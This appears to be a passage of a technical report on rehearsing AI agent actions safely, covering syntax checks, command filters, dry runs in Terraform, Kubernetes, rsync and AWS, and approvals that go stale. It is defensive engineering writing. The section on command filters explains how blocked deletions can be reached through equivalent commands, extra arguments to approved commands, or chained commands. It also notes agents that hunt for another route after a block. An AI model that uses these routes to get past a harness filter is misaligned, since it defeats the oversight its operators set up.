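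A higher total loss can be acceptable, since the 24 extra actions may be worth more than the harm they cause. It is a bad result if the team looks only at the risk of each action, which has fallen, and doesn't notice that the total has risen. A weekly limit on total loss would make the increase visible. The limit need not restrict how many ideas an agent tries in a properly isolated sandbox, because only actions in the real system add to the loss.

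### Affordable loss in business

Saras Sarasvathy, who studies how entrepreneurs make decisions, proposed a similar rule for starting companies, the principle of affordable loss. Her *Causation and Effectuation* (2001) contrasts decisions based on predicting the future with decisions based on controlling what one can, which she calls effectuation. Dew and colleagues (2009) trace the principle to that work and say it came from studies of expert entrepreneurs.

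In *The Affordable Loss Principle*, Sarasvathy (2006) explains the principle with the example of someone considering leaving a well-paid job to start a firm. A conventional analysis estimates the chance of success, the likely return and the money required, perhaps $2 million. Someone using affordable loss starts with the worst case and doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. They might decide that they could bear to lose $250,000 and two years, then design a business that requires no more than that. Martina (2019) divides this limit into what a person is able to lose and what they are willing to lose.

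Someone testing an agent benefits greatly from not needing probabilities, because *p* is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate. But the business rule doesn't transfer to agents automatically. An entrepreneur who invests $250,000 of savings and borrows nothing will generally lose no more than that, whereas a trial that costs $5 to run can destroy a database worth $50,000. The tester has to limit the possible loss by restricting what the agent can reach.

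The evidence for the business rule is also limited, because studies of experts can show how successful people decide, but not whether others who decided the same way failed. One of Sarasvathy's main examples is Tom Fatjo, who borrowed $7,000 for a garbage truck in 1970 and kept his accounting job for more than a year before founding a large waste company. The small loan and second income fit the principle well, but he also recalled committing himself to the business "Whatever it takes!", which sets no limit on what he would risk.

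### The value of keeping options open

Economists have another argument for testing before an irreversible action, and it applies even to people who don't mind risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) concluded that when a project may do irreversible environmental damage, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) set out the simplest version of the 1974 model. In this version, a landowner can develop the land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and by the later date the owner will have learned which choice is better.

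Let *K* be the later benefit of keeping the land as it is and *D* the later benefit of having developed it. Both are uncertain today. An owner who must choose before learning anything can do no better than the larger of the two averages. One who waits can choose the larger benefit in each case. The option value is the difference, where E means the average over possible outcomes:

E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*]).

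The value of what a landowner learns by waiting is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the information and make the same choice as before. Whether waiting is better also depends on the money the land might have earned if the owner had developed it from the start.

The same calculation works for an agent that wants to delete an apparently unused database table. Suppose deletion would save $1,000, but there is a 2% chance that another program depends on the table and the company would lose $50,000. Deleting the table immediately has an expected gain of zero, the same as keeping it. If a perfect trial showed whether anything depended on the table, the agent would delete it in 98% of cases and keep it in the rest. The expected gain would then be $980, so the company should pay no more than that for the trial.

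Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD likewise defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. A preview that nobody reads therefore has no option value, however long the agent waits. Railway's 48-hour delay is valuable because a company will probably notice within two days that its database has disappeared. The delay would be much less useful for a table that a program reads once a year.

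### Safe exploration

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The program has to try unfamiliar actions to find out which are good, but some of them may break the machine it controls. Researchers call the problem of learning without such accidents "safe exploration".

Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), noted that standard methods assume an agent can eventually get from any situation back to any other, which is false for a rover that drives into a crater it can't climb out of. Their method restricts the agent to ways of exploring that preserve its ability to return, with a probability that the user chooses. They tested it on simulated exploration of Martian terrain, among other problems. The restriction comes close to allowing only actions the agent can undo, but it depends on how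 well the agent can predict which slopes it can climb.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, discusses several approaches, including learning in a simulation and exploring only where mistakes are recoverable. For example, a small helicopter drone can try unfamiliar manoeuvres high above the ground because a person or a safer program would have time to take over, whereas the same manoeuvres close to the ground could destroy it.

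## Checking code without running it

A parse-only check looks for syntax errors in code or a request. It uses fewer resources than any other way to test an action, usually taking less than a second and needing no copy of the data. Its cost, *c* in the formula *c* < *p* × *d* × *L*, is close to zero, so the check is worthwhile even if it catches only a small share of harmful errors.

The check relies on a parser, a program that splits code into tokens, such as names, numbers, brackets and quoted text, and arranges them in a tree according to the language's grammar. For the line `if address in unsubscribed: delete(address)`, the top of the tree is an "if" statement, with one branch for the condition and another for the deletion. The *ast* page of Python's manual calls this kind of tree an abstract syntax tree. If a bracket is never closed, the tokens don't fit the grammar, and the parser reports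 an error instead of producing a tree.

The tree records how the parts of a line fit together, but not what the programmer wanted. If an agent reverses the newsletter script's condition by writing `not in` instead of `in`, the parser still builds a valid tree.

### Syntax, types and references

Some checks go beyond grammar. Each level catches a different error in the newsletter script:

| Level | What the check examines | Example of an error it catches |
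|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the text follows the grammar | A missing quotation mark after the subject line |
| Types and schemas | Whether each value is of the right kind | An issue number where the mailing function needs a list of addresses |
| References | Whether the things the code mentions exist | A misspelt function name or a missing template file |

The reversed condition passes all three, because it is grammatical, compares the right kinds of value and mentions only things that exist.

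`bash -n` checks the syntax of scripts in Bash, a common shell. According to GNU's *The Set Builtin*, the `-n` option makes Bash read commands without executing them, but interactive shells ignore it. An agent that turns it on in an interactive session therefore gets no check. Salewski (2020) explained this on a Bash mailing list to a user who had tried to check the misspelt command `eco HI` and got no error. A working syntax check would also have reported no error, because any word can be the name of a program and Bash looks for the program only when it runs the command.

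A syntax check prevents more harm in some languages than in others. Bash runs a script piece by piece, so an error near the end doesn't stop the commands before it. If the newsletter job were a Bash script with a missing quotation mark in its mailing step, it could delete the addresses and then fail before sending anything. Python compiles the whole file, or translates it into simpler instructions, before running any of it. The same mistake in a Python script would stop it before it deleted any addresses, so checking first mainly saves the agent a failed attempt.

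Parsing a Python file is also a weaker test than compiling it. Python's *Improve the docs of ast.parse regarding differences with compile()*, a change to the manual, gives the example of `return 42`, which parses on its own but doesn't compile because a return statement has to be inside a function. `py_compile` does the fuller check by compiling the files an agent names. According to Python's *py_compile*, it exits with a non-zero status if any of them fails, which a harness can detect automatically. It doesn't search folders, so it misses any file the agent forgets to name.

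Python code can compile with a misspelt function name in it, because Python looks the name up only when it reaches that line. By then the script may already have deleted data. Type checkers can find many such mistakes before the code runs, and so can language servers, which analyse a project and supply its errors and definitions to an editor. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, argues that coding agents fail when they guess at facts these tools already compute. For example, the agents invent functions or choose the wrong one of two similar names.

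Some checks of references have to examine the machine as well as the text. The web server nginx, for example, has a `-t` option that checks the syntax of its settings and then tries to open the files they mention, according to nginx's *Command-line parameters*. The result applies only to that machine at that moment, so settings that pass on an engineer's laptop can fail on a server that lacks one of the files.

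### Checking the arguments of a tool call

A harness can check a tool call much as it would check code, because each tool normally has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents rehearse tool calls with simulated responses. Before the system simulates a response, its validator checks the call against fixed rules from the schema. The tool must exist, every required argument must be present, and the call can't contain arguments the schema doesn't define. Each value must have the right type and fit any stated range, pattern or list of permitted values.

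These rules can't catch a value that has the right form but the wrong meaning. Suppose a tool for looking up share prices needs a ticker symbol, such as AAPL, and the agent supplies "Apple Inc." Both are text, so the call satisfies the type rule. So that it can catch such errors, Gecko also has a language model compare the arguments with the tool's written description.

Zhang and colleagues tested the validator with three helper models. With each, it accepted every correct call and caught every syntactic error. It caught 71% of semantic errors with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The result on syntactic errors is unsurprising, since a program can test directly whether a required argument is missing. The validator may have accepted every correct call partly because the helper was instructed to accept an argument when uncertain, which avoids false alarms but lets more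 errors through.

A stronger model would probably catch more of the semantic errors, but some can't be detected from the call and the tool's description alone. If the user asked about Microsoft and the agent looks up AAPL, the argument is a valid ticker, so a checker can find the mistake only by comparing the call with the user's request.

Gecko's argument validator made little difference to how often agents completed their tasks. GPT-4o completed 72.0% of a set of multi-step tasks with all of Gecko's components and 70.5% without argument validation, so invalid arguments were evidently not the main obstacle on those tasks.

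### Refusing edits that break the syntax

A coding agent can run a syntax check every time it edits a file. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first agents to do so. Its edit command replaced a range of lines and then ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code. If the edit introduced a serious error, the command discarded the edit, showed the agent the error and the text before and after the edit, and prompted it to try again.

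The researchers ran the agent on GPT-4 Turbo and gave it 300 tasks based on real problems in Python projects. They repeated the test without the linter, and again without the edit command, so the agent had to change files through the shell.

| Editing tools | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Edit command with the syntax check | 54 (18.0%) |
| Edit command without the check | 45 (15.0%) |
| Shell commands only | 31 (10.3%) |

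The edit command accounts for 14 of the extra tasks and the check for nine. Chance could explain much of a difference of nine tasks out of 300. The researchers did find a plausible reason the check would help, though. Agents without it often introduced a syntax error and then edited the same lines repeatedly.

In a larger run of 2,294 tasks, all with the check, 1,185 (51.7%) included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of this drop may be because harder edits are more likely to fail both the first time and the next.

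Even with the syntax check, repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks in Yang and colleagues' analysis. Another 52.0% failed because the agent's solution was wrong or too narrow, which a syntax check can't detect. A language model categorized the failures, and its labels matched the researchers' on 87% of a hand-labelled sample.

Some later agents still reject malformed edits. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes an agent that edits the syntax tree instead of lines of text, and its edit tool rejects any change that would leave the file invalid. The method needs a valid file to start from, so it can't repair one that is already broken. Newer models probably make fewer syntax errors than GPT-4 Turbo did, which would make the check less useful, but it still takes almost no compute.

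Other agents apply the edit and report the errors afterwards. In *openJiuwen* (2026), a language server analyses the code after each relevant change. The harness ranks the errors, removes duplicates and limits how many it passes to the model. Reporting type and reference errors works better than refusing the edits that cause them. When an agent renames a function in one file, every other file that uses the old name is broken until the agent updates it. A harness that refused every edit with a broken reference would block the first step of a correct change.

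A language server can also give incomplete answers. In one test in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026), a search for the uses of a piece of code found only one after 40 seconds, but found 14 after the researchers opened all the source files. An agent that relied on the first answer would have missed 13 places to update. On six small repairs in the same study, language-server searches gave no benefit, and the agent did best with ordinary text search. Six repairs are too few to be conclusive, and the experiment tested searching rather than error checking.

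Reading code covers lines that a trial run may never reach. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) notes that tools that watch a running program expose a defect only if some input leads to the faulty code. Such inputs are hard to find for command-line programs with many options, so the agents in the study read the source code first and used it to choose what to test.

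### Checks that run code or write files

Some commands that appear only to parse a program also run part of it. Perl's `-c` option is meant to check a program's syntax without executing it. According to a 2016 correction to the manual in Perl's bug tracker, it still executes any code in `BEGIN`, `UNITCHECK` or `CHECK` blocks and any `use` statements, which load other modules. Perl has to run some of this code early because it can change how Perl parses the rest of the file.

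Perl's syntax check, `perl -c`, runs any code in a program's `BEGIN` blocks. Effective Perl Programming's *know the phases of a perl programs execution* (2011) shows this with a one-line program that prints a greeting from a `BEGIN` block. Under `-c`, Perl prints the greeting and then reports that the syntax is OK. Checking a program whose `BEGIN` block deletes subscribers would therefore delete them.

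A failed check can do the same damage. In an example from Perl Maven's *BEGIN block*, the block comes before a syntax error, so Perl runs the block before it finds the error and stops. An agent that received only the error message might reasonably assume that no code had run. Another 2016 discussion in Perl's tracker mentions Perl syntax checkers that were off by default because checking somebody else's code this way is a security risk. An agent should check unfamiliar Perl in a sandbox.

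Python has a similar trap. An agent may test whether a script loads by running `python3 -c "import send_newsletter"`. Importing a file runs its top-level code, so if the newsletter script does its work there, the test deletes addresses and sends emails. Careful programmers put such work in a function that runs only when someone starts the script directly, but an agent can't assume that they did. `py_compile` avoids the problem because it compiles the file without running it.

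However, `py_compile` does write a file, saving the translated code in a cache, normally in a folder named `__pycache__`. This is rarely harmful, but a correct script may fail the check if the agent can't write to the folder. Python's built-in `compile()` function finds the same errors without saving anything. The nginx test also does more than read the settings. According to the Arch Linux manual page, it binds to the network addresses listed there, briefly claiming them as the real server would.

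### Valid commands with disastrous effects

The agent that deleted its user's home folder while trying to remove a file named `~` wrote a valid command but left out `./`. The syntax check `bash -n` passes both `rm -r ~` and `rm -r ./~`, because Bash's grammar doesn't require the `./`. When the commands run, Bash replaces the tilde in the first with the path of the home folder but treats the tilde in the second as part of an ordinary name.

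A parser catches an unmatched quotation mark but not a missing pair. `rm -r "backup 2025"` deletes one folder, while `rm -r backup 2025` deletes two others, `backup` and `2025`, if they exist. One report collected by Zhong and colleagues describes a command with malformed quoting that wiped an entire drive.

More ambitious tools try to work out a command's effects from its text. *Caruca* (2025) discusses two for shell scripts. ShellCheck looks for common mistakes, including some in how a script uses particular commands. Shseer follows a script's effects on files step by step, so it needs a description of every command the script uses. For example, it needs to know that `rm` without options succeeds on a file but fails on a folder or a missing path. Caruca produces these descriptions by running each command beforehand and recording how the files change, which lets Shseer analyse a script without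 running it.

### Filters on command text

A filter is meant to detect harmful commands from their text, whereas a parse-only check tests only whether the text is well formed. For example, `rm -r ~` should pass a parse-only check but fail a filter, while a harmless `echo` command with a missing quotation mark should fail the parse-only check.

Most harnesses come with rules for filtering shell commands. Each rule matches a pattern in the command's text and then allows the command, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules in six harnesses and found about 150 in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. Copilot's rules take up 5,600 lines of code.

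Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem that many different commands can have the same effect. A filter meant to prevent file deletion must block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and any other program that can delete a file. One command can also have many effects. In one report, attackers added arguments to approved commands to write files and run their own code. Agents can also join several commands on one line, so a filter that examines only the first may approve a deletion that comes after it. Parsing the line into separate commands helps with this last problem, but not with the other two.

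A filter is still useful against common accidents. A simple rule would stop an agent that types `rm -r ~` by mistake. A filter is much weaker against an agent that responds to a blocked command by looking for another way to do the same thing.

### Why the text doesn't determine the effect

A command's effect depends on its text and on the state of the machine when it runs. For example, `rm -r "$folder"` deletes whichever folder the variable names at that moment. Similarly, a script may have changed since a checker last approved the command that runs it. The checker could also read the variable and the script, but then it would need to analyse every program that the command starts.

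No filter can predict what every program will do, which is also a mathematical limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose a script runs a harmless calculation and then deletes a file. The script deletes the file only if the calculation finishes, so a filter that could always predict the deletion could also determine whether any calculation finishes. A filter can still be safe if it blocks every command it can't prove harmless, but it will then block many harmless ones.

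A database query can change data even if it begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. A harness might let an agent run any query that begins with this word, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that the word isn't sufficient evidence that a query is read-only, because a query can call functions and its effect also depends on the server. In the database program PostgreSQL, `SELECT nextval('invoice_number')` fetches the next invoice number and uses it up. `SELECT remove_unsubscribed()` would run whatever function a programmer had saved under that name, even if a reversed condition made it remove subscribers instead.

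Waghmare and Sufi recommend that a rule for treating a call as safer should recognise a specific, narrow form of query, instead of checking that dangerous words are absent. They ran three simple queries of an accepted kind on a PostgreSQL database and confirmed that the rows stayed the same, but they don't claim that other queries are safe. A read-only database account protects better, because the database enforces it whatever the query looks like. However, PostgreSQL lets programmers create functions that run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so a read-only account may still be able to change data by calling one.

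## Dry runs that report changes without making them

A command's effect depends on more than its text, but the program that runs it can often work out the effect from the data it is about to change. A dry run reports that effect without changing the data. For the newsletter script, a dry run would read the real subscriber file and list the addresses the script would delete, so the reversed condition would show up as 3,800 deletions instead of 200.

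Programmers mostly build dry runs in one of three ways. They put a condition, or guard, around each step that changes something, split the program into a planner and an executor, or make the changes in a database transaction and then roll it back. Each kind of dry run can differ from the real run in a different way.

### Guards around each change

With guards, the newsletter script would look something like this:

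```
keep   = subscribers who are not in the unsubscribed list
remove = subscribers who are in the unsubscribed list

if dry_run:
    print "would delete", remove
else:
    write keep to the subscriber file
```

In January 2026 the programmer Henrik Warne described adding a dry-run option to an application that generates reports, uploads them to a file server and sends notification emails. He used it almost every day to check that the settings were correct and everything was accessible. The main drawback was that it cluttered the code, because every major phase had to check whether it was in a dry run.

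Where the programmer puts the guard determines how much the dry run tests. Warne's guards skip the code that generates a report, so the dry run is fast but can't reveal a fault in that code. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, a design guide for tools that agents use, recommends using the same code for dry and real runs and guarding only the lines that write to disk, use the network or send messages. It also recommends an automatic test that compares the dry run's predictions with the results of a real run on sample data.

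If a programmer adds a new step and forgets to make it check for dry-run mode, the dry run carries out that step for real. Forgetting to ask for a dry run is just as dangerous. One of Warne's readers avoids this second mistake by reversing the default, so that a program for repairing database records changes nothing unless the user explicitly tells it to.

Even a well-placed guard leaves the write itself untested. Suppose the agent corrects the reversed condition, and the dry run now lists the right 200 deletions. The guarded lines, in Python, are:

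```
with open("subscribers.txt", "w") as f:
    f.write(keep)
```

Opening the file in `"w"` mode empties it immediately. The next line then fails, because `keep` is a list and `write` accepts only text. The real run would erase the whole subscriber file, even though the dry run looked perfect. A type checker or a trial write to a temporary copy could catch this mistake.

### A plan for a separate executor

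A program can instead save its intended changes as a plan, which another part of the program carries out later:

```
plan = one "delete" step for each unsubscribed address
save plan to a file

(a person or agent reviews the plan)

for each step in the saved plan:
    carry out the step
```

The advantage is that the executor follows the same list the reviewer read, whereas a program with guards works out the changes again in the real run. Another of Warne's readers does this by having the program print the shell commands that would make the changes, then passing them to the shell once they look right.

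The planner still has to predict what each step will do. If deleting a subscriber also deletes that person's order history, for example, the plan will omit this if the planner doesn't predict it. According to Agent-First CLI, Terraform's plans sometimes left out changes that its plug-ins calculated only when carrying out the plan.

### A transaction that ends in a rollback

In a database, the program can make the changes inside a transaction, inspect the result and then cancel everything:

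```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM subscribers
  WHERE address IN (SELECT address FROM unsubscribed);
SELECT count(*) FROM subscribers;
ROLLBACK;
```

The database really performs the deletion, so this kind of dry run finds errors that a prediction might miss, such as breaking a rule against deleting anyone with an unpaid invoice. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method in a system that runs actions generated by language models. One of the system's modes holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back.

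A rollback can still hide errors, because programmers can tell some databases to check certain rules only when a transaction commits. It also reverses only the changes inside the database, so it wouldn't recall a goodbye email that another program sent in response to a deletion.

### rsync and Terraform

The program rsync copies files between folders or computers. Its `--delete` option deletes destination files that don't exist at the source, so an agent that types the two folders in the wrong order can delete new work instead of outdated copies. The rsync manual warns that the option can be dangerous and recommends a dry run first.

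With the option `--itemize-changes`, the dry run lists each file that rsync would change. According to the manual, the real run that follows should produce exactly the same list, barring deliberate trickery and failed requests to the operating system, and any other difference is a bug. Requests can fail in the real run because some problems, such as a full disk, appear only when rsync tries to write. The dry run also sends no file contents, so it underreports the amount of data sent.

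HashiCorp's Terraform manages servers, databases and other infrastructure, using configuration files in which users describe what they want. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the configuration and proposes changes that would make them match. The `-refresh=false` option saves time by skipping the reading, but the plan may then be wrong if somebody has changed an object outside Terraform.

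A plan can reveal deletions that aren't obvious from the configuration. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, a user changes one value belonging to a randomly generated name. Terraform can't update that value in place, so the plan shows that Terraform will delete the name and create a new one. This is harmless for a random name, but replacing a production database this way could destroy its data. Terraform can also output the plan in a machine-readable format, so a harness could automatically stop any plan that contains a deletion.

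### Kubernetes and its webhooks

Kubernetes runs software across a group of computers called a cluster. Users submit descriptions of the objects they want, and a central program, the API server, checks and stores them. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes dry runs, describes two modes. The client-side mode prints the object the user's computer would send, without sending it. The server-side mode sends the object, and the API server runs every stage of processing except storage.

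One of those stages runs admission controllers, which are programs that can alter or reject a request. Administrators can add their own checks as admission webhooks, separate services that the API server calls. A webhook might have a side effect, such as recording every request in another database, and the API server can't detect this.

The makers of each webhook therefore have to declare its side effects. According to Kubernetes' current documentation, `None` means the webhook has no side effects, and `NoneOnDryRun` means it suppresses them during dry runs. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server processes a dry run only if all the admission controllers have declared that they have no side effects in a dry run. In the forum thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of software from the search company Elastic got an error instead of a dry run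 because its webhooks still listed their side effects as "Unknown". Refusing is inconvenient, but otherwise the dry run might have changed something, which can still happen if a webhook's declaration is false.

The request has to include `dryRun=All`. If an agent writes its own request and includes only `?dryRun`, with no value, the server treats it as a real request and can make the change. A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so an agent can't rehearse a change from an account that isn't allowed to make it.

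The server-side mode stops before controllers act, which is the most consequential part of many requests. Controllers are programs that act on an object once the server has stored it, for example by starting the software it describes. According to the documentation for Knative, an extension to Kubernetes, in a dry run the controllers do nothing, no software starts and nothing contacts external systems. A request that names a nonexistent version of a program could therefore pass the dry run but fail when made for real.

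### Permission tests at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual servers through its EC2 service. Many EC2 requests accept a `DryRun` parameter, but according to AWS's *dryRun*, it checks only whether the caller has the required permissions. AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* gives the example of testing a user's permission to terminate a server without actually terminating it. EC2 returns the error `DryRunOperation` if the user has permission and the error `UnauthorizedOperation` if not, so a harness that treats every error as a failure will misread a successful test.

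A permission test is useful for setting up accounts, but it doesn't protect against mistakes by an agent that already has too much permission. Such an agent will pass the test whether it is about to terminate the right server or the wrong one. The token the agent used in the PocketOS case had permission to delete the production volume, so a test like this would have passed.

In September 2026 AWS added a dry run to Kinesis, a service that carries streams of data records. It checks permissions, the request's parameters and whether the target exists. According to AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run*, it doesn't check whether the caller may use an encrypted stream's key, so a request can pass the dry run and then fail when made for real.

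Before then, customers often tested their permissions by sending a record that was deliberately too large, which Kinesis would reject after checking the permissions. AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026) points out that if the size limit ever changed, the request could succeed and write the record to a production stream. An agent that runs its own test by sending a request it expects to fail takes the same risk.

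### Ranking the dry runs by fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a trial's result matches what the real action would do. The table ranks these dry runs from lowest to highest.

| Dry run | What it does | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, client-side | Prints the object | The server would reject the object |
| EC2 | Checks permission | The agent has chosen the wrong server |
| Kinesis | Checks permission, parameters and the target's existence | The record contains the wrong data |
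| Terraform plan | Reads live objects and predicts changes | The cloud provider has run out of capacity |
| Kubernetes, server-side | Runs every stage except storage | The software won't start |
| rsync | Lists every file it would change | The disk is full |
| Rolled-back transaction | Makes the changes in the database, then cancels them | A rule applies only at commit |

The order near the top is debatable because the tools do different jobs. I rank them only by how much of the action's effect the dry run covers. Terraform comes below Kubernetes's server-side dry run because Terraform predicts what another company's service will do, whereas the Kubernetes server processes the request itself. The list of file changes is nearly the whole effect of an rsync run, but storing an object is often only the first step in what a Kubernetes request does.

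A dry run is riskier the closer it gets to performing the real action. *Cordon* (2026), a design for running an agent's task as a transaction, notes that early checks can block an effect before it does damage, while later checks can inspect more of what actually happened but may be too late to prevent harm. Running a deletion in a transaction and rolling it back is safe only because the database can undo the deletion.

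### When the dry run has side effects

A dry run that contacts a server can still affect it. Warne's dry run logs on to the file server to list its contents, which leaves entries in the server's records if it keeps them. AWS's *Testing your permissions* describes a dry run for its encryption-key service that costs as much as a real request and counts towards the same request limit, so an agent that ran thousands of these tests could cause AWS to reject real requests. Kinesis avoids this problem by giving dry runs a separate limit of one per second for each stream.

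The Kubernetes developers had to deal with side effects in their own admission controllers. The one that enforces quotas normally reduces the remaining quota when a request arrives, before it is clear whether the request will succeed. Without a change to the controller, a series of dry runs could have used up a quota without creating anything.

Planning can also run unfamiliar code. Terraform communicates with each cloud company through plug-ins called providers, which it must install and run to create a plan. A malicious or faulty provider could do harm during planning, even though `terraform plan` is supposed to leave the infrastructure unchanged. An agent that downloads someone else's configuration should therefore plan it in a sandbox without valuable credentials, as it should with Perl's syntax check.

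Some dry runs block other people from making changes. Terraform normally locks its record of the infrastructure while it plans, so other users may have to wait to make changes. Turning the lock off is dangerous if others might run commands at the same time. An open database transaction that is waiting for a person's review can also lock the rows it has changed. Patil and colleagues offer a second mode for this reason. It commits the change immediately and relies on a language model to write a command that reverses it. Other users can then continue, but the database no longer guarantees that the change can be undone.

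A rollback also doesn't restore sequence numbers. In PostgreSQL, a transaction that creates an invoice may take number 1,041 from a counter. If the transaction rolls back, the invoice disappears but the counter doesn't go back, so the next invoice is number 1,042. PostgreSQL does this so that concurrent transactions don't have to wait for one another. The gap is harmless in most programs, but an accountant who needs consecutive invoice numbers may have to explain it.

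A preview can be a security risk. Terraform's saved plan files contain passwords and other secrets in plain text, even if the user has marked them as sensitive and Terraform hides them on screen. An agent that attaches such a file to a public bug report would leak the secrets, so a harness should protect the preview as carefully as the credentials inside it.

### Steps that depend on missing results

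An agent's later actions often need the results of earlier ones. Suppose an agent has to create a customer account and then send an invoice to the new account number. The dry run of the first step creates no account, so the second step has no account number to use.

Dry-running each step of a sequence separately can produce false errors and miss real ones. If an agent uses Kubernetes dry runs to test creating an object and then updating it, the update fails with a "not found" error, although the real sequence would work. If the agent tests creating the same object twice, both requests pass, although the second real request would fail because the object would already exist.

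A dry run that fills in made-up values can mislead an agent. Kubernetes generates a random identifier for each new object, and the one in the dry run will probably differ from the real one. An agent that copies the dry run's identifier into its next command will then probably be referring to an object that will never exist. The original design left these identifiers empty to avoid this confusion.

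Terraform handles this better because it plans all the steps together. It records the dependencies between objects and marks values it can't predict as "known after apply", so the reviewer can see that a server will get an address but not what the address will be. This works when Terraform only has to pass the value along. It is less useful if the agent needs the value to decide what to do next, because the plan can't include steps the agent hasn't chosen yet.

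In a database, the agent can put all the steps in one transaction, so that each step runs on the results of the earlier ones, and then roll the transaction back. If the steps involve several services, the agent may have to preview and carry out one step at a time, or use a language model to predict the results that later steps need. Predictions let the dry run continue, but every later step then depends on a guess.

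### When the preview is out of date

A correct preview can become wrong if something changes before anyone acts on it, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. HashiCorp warns that other infrastructure changes may alter the effect of an earlier plan, so users should check the final plan again before applying it.

Agents are particularly prone to acting on outdated information because a language model takes time to respond. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this problem in agents that use web browsers. While an agent is choosing where to click, scripts, timers or new data may change the page it has read. Browsers don't let the agent check the page and click in one indivisible step. The paper's proposal is to check for relevant changes immediately before the click, which leaves less time for the page to change unnoticed but doesn't eliminate the risk.

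In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often approved actions become unacceptable as a system changes. They used five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a wireless sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to computers. They tested actions that were acceptable when a checker approved them against the system's state eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system, even though nobody had tried to interfere.

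Speed alone might not have helped much. In two of the systems, the verdict on a proposed action had changed after only one step in about 48% of cases, and longer delays made little difference. This figure includes rejected actions that became acceptable, so not all of the changes were dangerous.

The researchers then gave each approval an expiry time, calculated by dividing the system's distance from a safety limit by its recent change per step. For example, if a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, currently loses 4%, and has been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts six steps. If the action would take eight steps to arrive, the system uses a safe fallback instead. This reduced the share of approvals that had expired to between 0% and 1.8%.

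The method could reduce expired approvals partly by blocking more actions, including good ones. In the sensor network, however, it eliminated expired approvals while matching the average performance of the system without expiry times. It can fail if the system suddenly changes faster than before. The study shows that an approval can be correct and still be unsafe to use later, but its percentages aren't estimates for coding agents, because the simulated systems change continually and most files don't.

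### Tying the action to the preview

Saving the plan prevents the program from working out a different set of changes after the review. Terraform users can save a plan with the `-out` option and later apply that file. Terraform then makes only the changes listed in the plan. It doesn't ask for approval before applying a saved plan, so the harness has to ensure that somebody has approved the file. To stop the agent from replacing the approved file with one that nobody has reviewed, the harness can store it where the agent can't write to it.

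Terraform also rejects a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed. According to an answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each version of the record has an identifier for the series it belongs to and a serial number that increases with each new version. Terraform copies both into the plan and requires an exact match when the user applies it. Terraform makes a similar check on the software it uses. According to an error message quoted by Satish B (2026) in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply*, a saved plan works only with the configuration that produced it.

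The serial number tracks changes to Terraform's record, though, not to the infrastructure. If somebody resizes a server through the cloud provider's website, the number stays the same and Terraform still accepts the old plan. The check can also be too strict, because any new version of the record invalidates the plan, even if the change is unrelated.

Kubernetes can check whether an individual object has changed since an agent previewed it. Every object has a `resourceVersion`, which changes whenever the object does. An agent can include the version it previewed when it sends a replacement, and the server rejects the request with a "409 Conflict" error if the object has changed since. Partial updates, called patches, don't have to include the version, and the server doesn't make this check for an agent that omits it.

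Databases can do the same with a conditional write. If version 7 of the subscriber list was the one in the preview, the script can run:

```
UPDATE newsletter_lists
SET addresses = <new list>, version = 8
WHERE id = 1 AND version = 7;
```

If somebody has changed the list and increased its version number, the command updates nothing and the agent has to make a new preview. The database performs the check and the write as one indivisible operation, so nobody can change the list between the two.

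A version check detects changes only in the data it covers. Suppose the preview correctly lists 200 deletions, and five more people unsubscribe before the script runs. If the website stores their requests in a separate table, the subscriber list stays at version 7 and the check passes. The script then deletes the 200 subscribers in the plan and emails the five who just unsubscribed.

Working out the deletions again at the last moment would handle those five people correctly, but if a fault on the website marked another 1,000 people as unsubscribed after the review, the script would delete them too. It is safer to compare the new list of deletions with the approved one and stop for another review if they differ by more than a few addresses. The organisation has to choose that limit according to how bad a wrong deletion would be.

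A set of changes can also fail partway through. Kubernetes can't update several objects in one transaction, so an agent with five approved changes might complete three of them before the fourth causes a conflict. Every version check worked as intended, but the cluster is now in a state that nobody reviewed.

### Dry runs for agents

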